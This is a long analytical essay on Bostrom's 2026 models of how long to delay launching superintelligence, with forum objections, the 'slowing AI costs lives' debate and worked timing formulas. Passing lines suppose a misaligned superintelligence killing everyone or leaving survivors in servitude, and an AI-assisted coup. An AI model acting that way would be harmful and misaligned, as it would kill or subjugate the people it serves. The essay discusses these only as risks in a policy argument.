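A view that counts only living people must still specify what about them counts. Bostrom's 2026 models add up their quality-adjusted years of life. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment that this combines a person-affecting view with "impoverished welfarist utilitarianism". People also want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient considering risky surgery. Kulveit complained that a utilitarian planner makes the decision and the patient's preferences play no part.

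Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that its implications are worth working out because it might form part of a more plausible view. In the surgery case, the patient still decides, and the analysis can inform that decision. He also noted that most people already can't explain how their devices work, and thought AI might make the world easier to understand.

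The paper discusses family ties. A grandmother might accept a later launch for the sake of grandchildren who have time to wait, but they might want an earlier one for her sake. Bostrom expects these wishes to roughly cancel out. This is plausible for affection within families, but it doesn't cover the wish for humanity to continue. He says that wish belongs in an analysis of how to minimize existential risk, which he sets aside.

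This reply is less convincing. A living woman's wish for humanity to survive her is a fact about a living person, so a person-affecting view can leave it out only by holding that nothing matters to people except their own well-being. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the discussion took place, suggested considering a case in which everyone becomes infertile but otherwise lives happily until death. He is confident that almost any politician would call this extremely bad. If only well-being counts, there is nothing to regret, since everyone stays happy by stipulation, but it could be a terrible loss to billions of people if their wishes count too.

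Even moderate concern for later generations can greatly change the best delay. One reader reran Bostrom's basic model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. If the probability of catastrophe starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, purely self-interested people would do best to wait eight months. The more generous group would wait 11 years, which cuts the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%. They could still expect about 1,000 years of life, because the model assumes that a successful launch gives survivors 1,400. Each would give up 112 expected years, which is a large sacrifice, but it would reduce a future gain in life expectancy rather than the years people can already expect.

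An early launch is also less appealing to people who don't want to live for centuries, because the extra years are much of the reward for taking the risk. Several readers pointed out that few people or governments treat living that long as a priority, and that some find the prospect repellent. Such people might still want cures for cancer and dementia.

### Would earlier generations have gambled?

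Habryka also argued that any earlier generation that followed this reasoning would have risked everything on a slim chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago as a result.

The objection applies even if no one becomes immortal. Suppose people have 40 years left on average and are offered a treatment that lengthens every life but carries a 10% risk of extinction. If they count only their own years, they should accept once the treatment adds about four and a half years. If twenty generations in a row accepted such bargains, each would have made a good choice by its own standard, but humanity would have only a 12% chance of surviving them all.

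Bostrom didn't answer this directly. In response to Habryka's claim that the person-affecting view is no basis for public decisions, he argued that governments usually act on a narrower view, giving little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now and not much to foreigners alive today. Habryka replied that climate and nuclear-waste policies look decades or centuries ahead. Bostrom pointed out that governments spend far less on these policies than on their current citizens. He may be right about the spending, but that doesn't show that a generation would be entitled to risk the existence of everyone who would come after it.

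A defender could say that no earlier generation had a worthwhile gamble available. A self-interested person with 40 years left and 1,400 to gain should demand at least a 3% chance of success, and no alchemist could offer that. This answers Habryka's version of the objection, because a truly tenuous chance would fall below that threshold. But if the prize were a billion years, as Bostrom imagined in 2003, one chance in 25 million would be enough. The defense would also make our existence a matter of luck, because if medieval doctors had found a gamble with a 5% chance of success, they should have taken it.

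A more promising idea, from the discussion under Lewis's post, is that every generation may do better if each looks after those that follow, instead of caring only about people alive at the time. People alive now have benefited from those who came before. But the dead can't punish a generation that stops doing this, so self-interest alone won't sustain the practice without some concern for people who don't exist yet.

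Defenders can also accept the conclusion and insist that people who never exist lose nothing. This position is consistent but hard to accept. Most people would be appalled if the Romans had knowingly taken a 10% risk of ending humanity so that each of them could live a few more years.

### A 97% chance of killing everyone

The simplest calculation in Bostrom's 2026 paper compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. If people have 40 years left without it and 1,400 with it, launching raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. Bostrom adds in a footnote that this probability can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies.

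One reader pointed out that, under this arithmetic, a 97% chance that everyone dies counts the same as certain death for 97% of people and 1,400 years of life for the rest. The reader argued that most people would find the certain deaths horrifying, and that the gamble is worse for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, because it would probably leave nobody to rebuild. If 97% of people died, about 250 million would survive.

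Bostrom replied that the calculation shows only that life expectancy would rise, and that he didn't mean it to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. Later models in the paper allow for the possibility that extra years matter less to people who already have many. He also argued that killing people chosen by lottery is morally different from allowing a technology to go ahead. A lottery, he said, produces very unequal outcomes even if everyone starts with the same chance, whereas in the shared gamble everyone lives or dies together.

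Those are fair distinctions, and the reader conceded overlooking the one about inequality. But they don't remove the difficulty, which also arises at much lower risks. For a catastrophe probability that starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the reader found that launching is optimal in Bostrom's basic model when the risk is still 32%. In expected deaths, that equals the certain loss of 2.6 billion people. The comparison shows how heavily this result depends on treating the end of humanity as nothing more than a large number of deaths. It doesn't prove that such a launch would be wrong, since surgeons and patients accept risks of that size when the alternative is worse.

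### Fates worse than death

Bostrom's calculations allow for a good launch, a launch that kills everyone, and ordinary life without superintelligence. A reader who posts as cousin_it objected that there could be a worse outcome, in which the people who control a superintelligence align it with their own wishes and keep everyone else in permanent servitude.

Another reader answered that slavery would have no economic purpose once machines did every job better. But cousin_it thought some powerful people would still want to dominate others, as kings did when they made their subjects grovel. Nobody can say how likely that is, but medicine that could keep people healthy for centuries could also be used on prisoners.

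Suppose a launch has a 60% chance of giving people 1,400 good years, a 30% chance of killing everyone and a 10% chance of trapping people in servitude for 1,400 years. If servitude is no worse than death, each person can expect 840 good years. If a year of servitude is as bad as a good year is good, the expected value falls to the equivalent of 700 good years. If it is ten times as bad, the expected value is minus 560, and people would be better off without the launch.

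One reader suggested that Bostrom had deliberately left out fates worse than death, as part of the "arcane" considerations that he sets aside along with aliens and simulations. Another replied that such fates are not arcane, since people suffer them every day. The omission matters more because Bostrom does mention that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. He takes this as a reason why people could tolerate an even higher chance of misalignment, which is true only if the survivors would have lives worth living.

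Whether the risk of fates worse than death favors delay depends on how the world uses the time. If people used it to agree on limits to the power of whoever controls superintelligence, servitude would become less likely. But Bostrom warns that a pause with an exemption for national security could shift development to the military and raise the risk of an AI-assisted coup. Such a pause could reduce the risk of death while increasing the risk of servitude.

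## The claim that slowing AI costs lives

In public debate, people who want to slow AI are often accused of causing the deaths that would occur during a delay. The best-known version of this accusation is from Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) wrote, "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives." He considers deaths "a form of murder" if an AI that was prevented from existing would have averted them. His examples include deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire.

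Earlier that year, a Twitter user named Josh Cason had made a similar appeal to people calling for a moratorium. He asked them to "have a heart" and think of anyone with a terminal illness who couldn't wait. The journalist Kelsey Piper quoted him in *The costs of caution* because she thought his objection deserved a full answer.

Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that advanced AI could save many of his relatives if it came soon enough, and that most people have relatives in the same position. In 2026 he wrote that a pause would probably cause "grave harm" to billions of living people. Another writer on the Effective Altruism Forum calculated that a ten-year pause would "kill" about 680 million people. The example assumed that the pause would cut the risk of catastrophe from 2% to 1%, which would save about 82 million lives in expectation.

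Yudkowsky and Soares titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom wrote that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". Most people who ever lived are already dead, and everyone alive now will die too unless medicine changes radically.

Politicians and company leaders usually promise cures without accusing people who would slow AI of murder. *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?* (Demsas, 2026) collects several of these promises. US Interior Secretary Doug Burgum expects AI to cure cancer and eliminate drudgery. Energy Secretary Chris Wright speaks more cautiously of turning most cancers into manageable conditions. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has in mind tools that predict the shapes of proteins and speed up drug discovery. Greg Brockman of OpenAI promoted the story of a man who used ChatGPT to help arrange a personalized vaccine for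 his dog's cancer. Of these promises, only Dario Amodei's, in which AI models build better models until one can solve almost anything, requires something like superintelligence.

### Small risks and large ones

Some people who make the claim think AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Andreessen expects neither utopia nor apocalypse, and says humans will always be the masters of technology. Barnett admits that his case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low. He also doubts that a pause would reduce the risk much. He argues that aircraft, elevators and anesthesia became safer because people used them widely, found the faults and fixed them.

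Learning from accidents works when they leave survivors. Engineers can study a crashed aircraft and change the next one, but nobody could learn from an AI launch that killed everyone. Barnett would reply that weaker systems will fail first and developers will learn from those failures what to fix. This is plausible as long as the later failures resemble the earlier ones.

He would accept a one-year delay if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. That would save 820 million expected lives, while about 62 million people would die during the wait. He would refuse to wait a decade for a single point, because he estimates that nearly a billion people would die in the meantime. At today's death rate the number would be about 620 million, still far more than the 82 million expected lives that one point would save. Many people who favor delay could agree with both judgments. They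 disagree with him mainly about how much a year's delay would reduce the risk.

In Bostrom's models, by contrast, launching is often the better choice even when the risk is high. He compares building superintelligence to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during the operation but will probably die within months without it. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette, because someone who declines to play can go home safely. But he says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

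Amodei fits neither description. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagined "a country of geniuses in a data center" compressing a century of biological progress into five to ten years. *The Adolescence of Technology*, which he published in January 2026, is about the dangers. In Häggström's summary, these include AI with the wrong goals, deliberate misuse, concentrated power, lost jobs and unforeseen problems.

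Amodei's main argument against stopping in *The Adolescence of Technology* was that if companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would continue, and nobody had a way to make them stop. The argument is that a delay would fail to make the world safer, so it would apply even if AI had no medical value. One reader replied that Amodei had no better grounds for predicting that cooperation would fail than others had for predicting that alignment would fail, since a country of geniuses in a data center would also be unprecedented.

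Amodei is one of the people most confident that AI will save lives, yet he also wants its developers to slow down. By June 2026 his company was discussing how the world might pause frontier development. Its co-founder Jack Clark compared the situation to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake, according to Quartz (2026). Amodei called for slower progress in September. Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?* (2026) reports his view that AI could speed up drug design and cancer genetics, along with his warnings about misuse, economic disruption and loss of control.

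### What the claim assumes

The full accusation combines four claims:

1. Advanced AI will prevent a great many deaths.
2. Delaying AI postpones this by about as long as the delay.
3. Causing that postponement is morally comparable to killing.
4. Going faster adds too little risk of catastrophe to outweigh the lives saved.

The two claims about medicine are enough to establish that a delay would lead to deaths. The comparison with killing adds the charge that delay is blameworthy, which an opponent of delay doesn't need. The opponent does need the claim about catastrophe, because a policy that leads to some deaths can still prevent more.

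Piper argues that AI could bring medical benefits by replacing tens of thousands of top biomedical researchers with hundreds of millions of better ones. If people would otherwise have cured cancer in 2200, she thinks there is a good chance such AI could do it within years. A reader objected that researchers often aren't the bottleneck. Scientists designed COVID-19 vaccines very quickly, but testing, making and distributing them took much longer.

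Another reader answered that the gain could still be enormous. If AI capable of this research arrived in 2035 and a cancer cure then took five years to reach patients, they would get it in 2040 instead of 2200. A delay would also do harm even if trials were slow. If the AI arrived in 2036, patients would get the cure in 2041, after another year of cancer deaths.

A pause might postpone cures by less than its own length. Bostrom warns that if hardware and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI could advance suddenly when the pause ends. He lists this as a danger, since sudden progress is harder to control, but it would also let medical research make up some of the lost time. A pause could also delay cures for longer than planned if governments kept extending it.

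Inventing a cure doesn't guarantee that patients receive it, either. Demsas cites figures showing that hepatitis C drugs cure about 95% of people who take them, but about two-thirds of patients don't get proper treatment. If poor patients have to wait decades for AI's cures, a short delay in inventing them may cause fewer deaths than a simple count suggests.

### Harm or forgone benefit

Barnett wrote that a pause would cause grave harm. A reader objected that delayed medical progress is only a forgone benefit. Barnett replied that if he were dying of cancer and someone stopped a cure from being developed in time to save him, he would think that person had harmed him, whatever they called it.

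The reader pointed out that patients sue a factory whose pollution gives them cancer, but not a scientist who retires a year before discovering a cure, or an agency that denies the scientist a grant. Barnett thought the important difference was force. He argued that a government that forcibly stops AI companies from speeding up medicine harms patients, just as a gunman harms a patient by stopping a surgeon from saving the patient's life. A scientist who retires, in his view, merely declines to contribute.

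The reader agreed with the conclusion about the gunman but not with the reason for it. A surgeon who walks out halfway through an operation also harms the patient, without forcing anyone to do anything. Someone who forces a scientist to retire harms the scientist but, in the reader's view, not the people whom later discoveries might have helped. Patients have a claim on a surgeon who has started operating, but they generally have no claim on discoveries that nobody has made yet, except perhaps where the public has already paid for the work.

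Barnett said lawsuits were irrelevant, because his point was about deaths that people should try to prevent. The reader then conceded that anyone who dies is harmed, but maintained that the disease is responsible. The choice of words matters because people demand stronger reasons for a policy that harms someone than for one that fails to help. If a pause is called harmful, its supporters therefore have to give stronger reasons for it. The reader noted that Bostrom writes of a delay's "cost" rather than its harm.

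The use of force doesn't settle the matter. Patent law forcibly stops companies from making cheap copies of new drugs, and some patients die because they can't afford the originals. People who defend patents don't usually deny those deaths, but argue that patents lead to more new drugs, which save more lives in the end.

People who block research can be partly responsible for deaths that the research would have prevented. Suppose a drug company kidnapped a rival's scientist a week before she finished a vaccine, to protect its sales. Most people would hold the company partly responsible for the deaths that followed, even though the patients had no legal claim on the vaccine.

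The company is especially blameworthy because of its motive and because the vaccine would almost certainly have worked. A government that halts AI development because AI might kill everyone has a much better reason. In Barnett's example, the operation endangers only the patient. If it also had a one in ten chance of releasing a gas that would kill everyone in the hospital, a person who stopped the surgeon would be protecting the others. Hardly anyone would call it murder if the patient died as a result.

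The comparison with killing also applies to launching. Someone who thinks failing to prevent a death is as bad as causing one can count 62 million deaths against a year's delay, but must also count 82 million expected deaths against launching for each percentage point of risk that the delay would have removed. Someone who thinks causing a death is worse should give those 82 million extra weight, since the developers would have helped to cause them. On either view, the comparison with killing adds no further argument for speed.

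Barnett could reply that people will certainly die during a delay, whereas the catastrophe is only possible. But nobody can be certain that AI would have saved those people.

How much blame a delay deserves also depends on who delays and how. When OpenAI paused its own training, it was closer to the scientist who retires, and under Barnett's distinction it would not count as harming anyone in this way. A government moratorium is closer to his gunman. Holding back a finished superintelligence, the kind of pause Bostrom most often recommends, is the most troubling case because it resembles locking up an existing medicine while patients die.

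### The comparison with drug approval

Economists have made a similar complaint about drug regulators since the 1970s. In 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, most of them outside the United States, Congress began requiring companies to prove that new drugs worked. Critics argued that the longer trials this required kept dying patients from getting good drugs.

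They thought regulators had a reason to be too cautious, because the victims of a dangerous drug appear in newspapers and courtrooms, while patients who die waiting for a good one seldom know that it could have saved them. Tristan Harris, who hosts the podcast of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit critical of the AI race, says that accelerationists now speak of an "invisible graveyard" of people whom faster AI might have saved. In the center's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, he suggests that AI companies use this argument to justify a dangerous race and avoid regulation.

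The complaint about drug regulators can be correct. Suppose a new drug would save 10,000 lives a year, but has a one in ten chance of a hidden fault that would kill 300,000 people before anyone noticed. Two more years of trials would find any such fault. Waiting would lead to 18,000 expected deaths and immediate release to 30,000, so the trials are worthwhile. If the chance of a fault were one in twenty, waiting would lead to 19,000 expected deaths and immediate release to 15,000, so the trials would cause more deaths than they prevented.

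In a June 2026 essay, Amodei accepted much of this reasoning for AI. He wrote that regulation makes products safer but can reduce their benefits and discourage innovation, and that regulators often lack the information to decide well. He still proposed legislation on testing frontier models. A reader of *The costs of caution* pointed out that societies often accept such trade-offs, such as when they require drug trials or restrict research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them.

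Superintelligence differs from a drug in ways that strengthen the case for caution. Regulators can withdraw a bad drug, but people might have no way to withdraw a hostile superintelligence. Companies can test a drug on a few thousand volunteers, and nobody knows how to limit the launch of a superintelligence in that way. A dying patient can sometimes take an experimental drug without endangering anyone else, but granting Cason's appeal on behalf of the terminally ill would expose healthy people to the danger too.

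Superintelligence also has larger possible benefits than a new drug, since it might treat nearly all diseases rather than one. The comparison with slow drug trials is a good reason to count the people who die waiting for superintelligence, but it can't show that the wait is too long.

### Medical AI without superintelligence

Soon after Andreessen's manifesto appeared, a writer in Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine. Many people who want to prohibit superintelligence are not calling for that. Preventing car crashes, one of Andreessen's examples, doesn't obviously require superintelligence, so a ban limited to superintelligence could preserve that benefit.

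Emilia Javorsky, a physician, argues that specialized AI tools are the better way to fight cancer. AI already helps radiologists find breast tumors, chemists design drugs and predict which ones will be toxic, and surgeons check whether they have removed the whole tumor. She says small companies and universities build these tools from carefully chosen data, and she doubts that putting all human knowledge into one giant model would do as well.

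Javorsky also objects to the cost. Companies will spend more than $540 billion on building superintelligence and its infrastructure in 2026, by her figures, while the US National Cancer Institute receives $7.2 billion. But investors who gave up on superintelligence wouldn't necessarily fund cancer research instead. Javorsky works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the prohibition, so she has a stake in the answer, as AI companies do.

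Barnett expects specialized tools such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, to do much less for health than general-purpose AI workers. He argues that more spending on medical research in 1925 wouldn't have given hospitals MRI scanners, because the scanners depended on other industries, including large-scale production of liquid helium. He thinks general AI is dangerous for the same reason that it is useful, so nobody can remove the danger and keep all the benefits.

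A ban that spares medical AI would still lead to many deaths if Barnett is right, but to few if Javorsky is right. Medical AI also needs safeguards. A reader of Piper's essay warned that an AI as good with viral genomes as GPT-4 was with language could threaten civilization.

The wording of a ban also matters. The *Statement on Superintelligence* would allow specialized medical systems. Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty, which would restrict computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms, could make many such systems harder to build. But a halt to new models wouldn't remove existing ones. The drugmaker Novo Nordisk already uses Anthropic's Claude to reduce the paperwork for clinical trials, and could keep doing so during a pause.

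Fewer people would die during a delay if medicine progressed without superintelligence. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. They might then prefer to wait 50 years for a much safer launch. If the death rate fell by the same proportion, they would face five years at today's rate and 45 at a tenth of it, which is equivalent to 9.5 years at today's rate. A reader complained that Bostrom says such a breakthrough could push the best launch date back considerably but hardly examines how likely it is. Bostrom doubts that near-superintelligent AI would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then more time to reach patients around the world. But he gives no probability for a breakthrough, so his main results could favor speed too strongly if medicine advances well without superintelligence.

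### Accepting the cost of delay

Some people who favor delay believe that they or their families would lose a great deal from it. When Piper wrote *The costs of caution*, her grandparents were in their nineties, and she thought faster AI might be their best chance of living more than a few years longer. She still wanted developers to slow down, because she thought the risk of an irreversible catastrophe was too high. She also criticized people who argue for caution by dismissing AI as a toy, since AI is dangerous only if it can become powerful enough to do great good as well.

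One of her readers had thought about the same question while his wife was dying. He concluded that the risks were too great, even if people like his wife wouldn't benefit, and wrote that cost-benefit analysis is "often very sad like that."

The computer scientist Emma Pierson carries a mutation that gives her a high risk of cancer, and at 35 she had her ovaries removed to reduce that risk. In *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, published in June 2026, she admits to hoping that the next powerful models will disappoint, partly because she doesn't expect AI to cure cancer soon. She may therefore think she is giving up less than Piper or the widower did.

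Other supporters of delay dispute that speed benefits people alive today. Fast development could harm them by causing mass unemployment, disrupting elections and concentrating power before governments can respond. Counting only deaths from disease leaves out these harms.

Piper and Pierson can speak only for themselves, and other patients may want to take the risk. Those who don't want to take it also have a complaint, because a failed launch of superintelligence would kill them along with those who do.

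## How long to wait: one model solved under both views

Bostrom's figure of 97%, the risk below which launching superintelligence today gives people more expected years than never launching it, comes from two estimates. Without superintelligence, the average person has 40 years left, roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus a median age of a little over 30. After a successful launch, people would have 1,400, if medicine held everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if

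(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

where *p* is the catastrophe probability.

The answer depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If a successful launch gave people 60 years instead, because ageing proved hard to treat, the break-even probability would be 33%. If the launch also made each year twice as good, this would rise to 67%. With 1,400 years, doubling their quality raises the break-even probability only from 97.1% to 98.6%.

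This test can show that launching today is better than never launching, but not that today is a good date, because it leaves out every later date. Suppose *p* is 50% now and falls by a tenth each year. Launching today gives people 700 expected years, far more than the 40 they would have without a launch. But waiting a little over nine years would give them about 910, so a launch today can pass the test easily and still leave everyone with about 210 fewer years of life expectancy than waiting would.

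### Adding time

Bostrom's basic timing model uses four numbers. The probability of catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and falls each year by a fraction *g*, the safety progress rate. With *p*₀ at 20% and *g* at 10%, the probability is 18% after one year and 16.2% after two. A person's yearly chance of dying is *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after a successful one. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 1/40, or 2.5%, to match 40 years of remaining life, and *m*₁ at 1/1,400.

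In continuous form, the probability after *t* years is

*p*(*t*) = *p*₀e^(−*rt*), where *r* = −ln(1 − *g*).

For *g* = 10%, *r* is about 0.105. The fraction of today's people who are still alive after *t* years is e^(−*m*₀*t*), so their average remaining life is

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*(*t*)) / *m*₁.

The first part is the time they live before the launch. The second is their chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times 1,400 years.

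The best date is the one that makes *E*(*t*) as large as possible. Calculus gives it directly, but it is easier to see by asking what people gain and lose by waiting slightly longer. Per year of waiting, and as a share of the 1,400 years they hope for:

- They gain *rp*, because the launch becomes less likely to kill them.
- They gain *m*₁, because they also live through the year of waiting.
- They lose *m*₀(1 − *p*), because they may die before a launch that would have worked.

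When *p* is 20%, they gain 2.18% and lose 2.00%, so they should wait. When it has fallen to 18%, they gain 1.97% and lose 2.05%, so they have waited too long. The gains and losses balance at the launch threshold,

*p*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*) = 0.0243 / 0.1304 ≈ 18.6%.

The best wait is the time *p* takes to fall from *p*₀ to the threshold *p*\*, which is ln(*p*₀/*p*\*) / *r*. This is eight months if *p* starts at 20% and 9.4 years if it starts at 50%. If *p* starts below the threshold, the best wait is zero.

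If safety research makes no progress, *r* is zero and the threshold becomes 97%, the same as in the choice between now and never, because a later launch would be no safer than an earlier one.

Even someone who accepts every assumption in Bostrom's model has little reason to insist on waiting exactly eight months, rather than launching today or waiting as long as five years. His formula gives people a life expectancy of 1,120 years if they launch today and 1,121 if they wait eight months. Waiting 16 months is about as good as not waiting, and waiting five years lowers life expectancy by only about 2%, to 1,094 years.

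The threshold also doesn't depend on how dangerous the technology is at the start. The wait is longer if the starting risk is 50% than if it is 20%, but the launch happens at 18.6% either way. If a breakthrough suddenly halved the risk from 50% to 25%, anyone following the formula would launch 6.6 years earlier, still at 18.6%. Living people would benefit because fewer would die waiting, but the launch would be no safer. To make it safer, researchers would have to speed up later safety progress, which lowers the threshold.

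### Fast and slow progress

Faster safety research can shorten or lengthen the wait, depending on how fast the research already is. The waits below are for a starting probability of 50%. Bostrom gives all of them except the one for 5% progress. That wait and the thresholds follow from his formula.

| Yearly fall in the catastrophe probability | Launch threshold | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None |
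| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 1 year |

With progress of 1% a year, waiting a year lowers the probability of catastrophe from 50% to 49.5%. During that year 2.5% of people die, half of whom would have survived an immediate launch. Waiting therefore lowers people's average chance of survival by 1.25 percentage points through these deaths and raises it by only half a point through added safety. With progress of 90% a year, the probability of catastrophe falls to 0.5% in two years, after which waiting longer has almost no benefit.

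The longest waits come at intermediate rates of progress. If the risk at launch starts at 50%, the longest wait the formula gives is about 9.6 years, when the risk falls by 7% or 8% a year. Longer waits require a higher starting risk. At 99%, even a fall of 0.1% a year justifies waiting 58 years, because launching would almost certainly kill everyone and people have little to lose by delaying.

### Solving it for the impersonal view

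For a total utilitarian, the danger that limits the wait is the yearly background extinction risk *d*, not the deaths of individuals. Bostrom credits Binder (2021) with a minimal model of this trade-off. It assumes that a successful launch ends the background risk, and that the aim is to make a successful launch as likely as possible. The best date is the one that maximizes

e^(−*dt*) × (1 − *p*(*t*)),

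the chance that humanity survives the wait multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well.

Each year of waiting adds *rp* and costs *d*(1 − *p*), so the threshold is

*p*\* = *d* / (*d* + *r*).

Apart from the tiny *m*₁, this is the person-affecting formula with the extinction rate in place of the death rate. In this simple model, the two views differ only in which danger counts during the wait. A person is much more likely to die in a given year than humanity is to go extinct, so living people have more reason to hurry.

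With a starting probability of 20% and progress of 10% a year, the formula gives these waits:

| Background extinction risk | Chance of extinction over a century | Launch threshold | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 63% | 8.7% | 8 years |
| 0.1% a year | 10% | 0.94% | 29 years |
| 0.01% a year | 1% | 0.09% | 51 years |

Each tenfold cut in the background risk adds only about 22 years to the wait, because the probability of catastrophe falls by a constant fraction each year and takes about 22 years to fall tenfold.

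These waits are far shorter than the delay of up to 10 million years that one percentage point of safety could be worth in *Astronomical Waste*. Here, the first year of waiting removes two percentage points of risk, but after 51 years less than a tenth of a point remains for further waiting to remove.

Most of the difference would remain even if background risk were zero. Waiting would then lose only about a billionth of the future per year. Using that billionth in place of *d*, the best wait would still be only about 160 years. A wait of 10 million years could be best only if safety research removed less than a millionth of the remaining risk each year and continued the whole time. If research makes ordinary progress, the best wait is much shorter than the delay the 2003 argument would allow.

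On an impersonal view, even slow progress can justify waiting for centuries. If the probability of catastrophe started at 20% and fell by 0.1% a year, and the background risk were 0.01% a year, the same formula would give a wait of about 790 years. On a person-affecting view, with the same starting probability, people should launch at once, because nearly all of them would be dead long before the research made much difference.

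### What each view would give up

The two formulas give the best date under each view, but not how much worse the other view's date is by the same standard. The next table compares several dates by both standards, again with a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year. Background extinction risk is 0.1% a year, and the life expectancies are based on Bostrom's death rates.

| Launch after | Catastrophe probability at launch | Chance of a successful launch, counting the wait | Life expectancy of people alive now |
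|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | 20% | 80% | 1,120 years |
| 8 months | 18.6% | 81% | 1,121 years |
| 11 years | 6.3% | 93% | 1,006 years |
| 29 years | 0.9% | 96% | 692 years |
| 51 years | 0.1% | 95% | 420 years |

For a total utilitarian, launching after eight months instead of 29 years would be much worse, because it would lower the chance of a good future from 96% to 81%. But people alive now would lose about 430 expected years of life by waiting the full 29 years. Most of the safety gain comes in the first 11 years, which would raise the chance of a good future to 93% and reduce living people's life expectancy by only a tenth. The remaining 18 years would add three percentage points and reduce their life expectancy by far more.

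One of Bostrom's readers arrived at an 11-year wait by allowing a sacrifice of a tenth of life expectancy. The reader then applied the same test to every case in Bostrom's table of waits. Every launch, including those that had been immediate, moved back by at least four years, and many moved back by 10 to 20. The sacrifice achieves nothing where safety research makes no progress, because the later launch is no safer.

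The reader also tried a much larger sacrifice, half of people's life expectancy, which would delay every launch in the table by at least 28 years. People would still have more than 550 expected years if the catastrophe probability started at 20% or less, and about 350 if it started at 50%. In the 20% case, they would wait about 38 years, and the risk at launch would fall to roughly 0.35%. Giving up the first tenth of their life expectancy would lower the risk by more than 12 percentage points, while giving up the next four-tenths would lower it by about six more.

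This makes a compromise between the views look more attractive than their preferred dates suggest. But that depends on the 1,400 years, because giving up a tenth is easier for someone who expects a thousand years than for someone who expects 50.

### The death rate

At a death rate of 2.5% a year, about 200 million people would die in the first year of a delay. About 62 million people actually die each year, or 0.76% of the world's population. INED's *All countries*, a table from France's demographic institute based on United Nations estimates, has nearly the same rate, 7.7 deaths per 1,000 people.

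The gap arises because people's risk of dying is seldom constant. A 30-year-old with about 40 years left will probably survive the next ten, but the model gives everybody a 22% chance of dying in that time. It therefore counts about 1.8 billion deaths over a ten-year wait, compared with about 620 million at the present rate. A constant rate must be 2.5% a year to give people an average of 40 years left, while the present rate of 0.76%, held constant, would give them more than 130. No constant rate can match both the average remaining life and the present death rate, but for a wait of a few years, the number of deaths during those years matters more.

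Bostrom doesn't run the model with the actual rate. Putting 0.76% into his formula gives

*p*\* = (0.0076 − 0.0007) / (0.0076 + 0.1054) ≈ 6.1%.

The threshold falls by two-thirds. The best wait grows from eight months to about 11 years if the starting risk is 20%, and from 9.4 years to 20 if it is 50%. This is the most important correction to the basic model because it requires no change in moral view and no guess about future technology.

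Eleven years is somewhat too long, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age. A country's death rate can stay steady as babies replace the dead, but babies born during the wait don't count under this view. If the yearly death rate among today's people had risen to 0.9% by the launch, the threshold would be 7.2% and the best wait would be between nine and ten years, still more than ten times the original answer.

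The correction doesn't always favor waiting. If safety research lowers the risk by only 1% a year, the threshold at the actual death rate is 39%, so people facing a 20% risk should still launch immediately.

### The length of the prize and the pace of research

One of Bostrom's readers complained that he seemed to have picked 1,400 years to get the answers he wanted. The reader said that a million or a billion years would make an immediate launch best in all but extreme cases. Bostrom agreed that the number was "picked somewhat arbitrarily", but pointed out that his more elaborate models, with discounting and risk aversion, don't produce that result.

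The basic model doesn't have it either. However long people could live after a successful launch, the threshold can't rise above *m*₀ / (*m*₀ + *r*), which is 19.2% with progress of 10% a year. From a starting risk of 50%, raising the lifespan after launch from 1,400 years to a billion shortens the best wait from 9.4 years to 9.1.

Shorter lives make much more difference. The table changes one of Bostrom's inputs at a time, starting from a risk of 20%.

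| Change | Launch threshold | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.6% | 8 months |
| A successful launch gives unlimited life | 19.2% | 5 months |
| It gives 100 years | 11.5% | 5 years |
| It gives 60 years | 6.4% | 11 years |
| Actual death rate of 0.76% | 6.1% | 11 years |
| Safety progress of 5% a year | 32% | None |
| Safety progress of 20% a year | 9.8% | 3 years |

People who doubt that superintelligence could defeat ageing therefore have good reason to wait longer, even if they care only about those alive now, because they would risk the same 40 years for a much smaller gain.

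Safety progress is the hardest input to estimate. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies the same basic condition to the regulation of AI companies and observes that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the danger. Without that measurement, a formula can turn a belief about research into a waiting time, but it can't support that belief.

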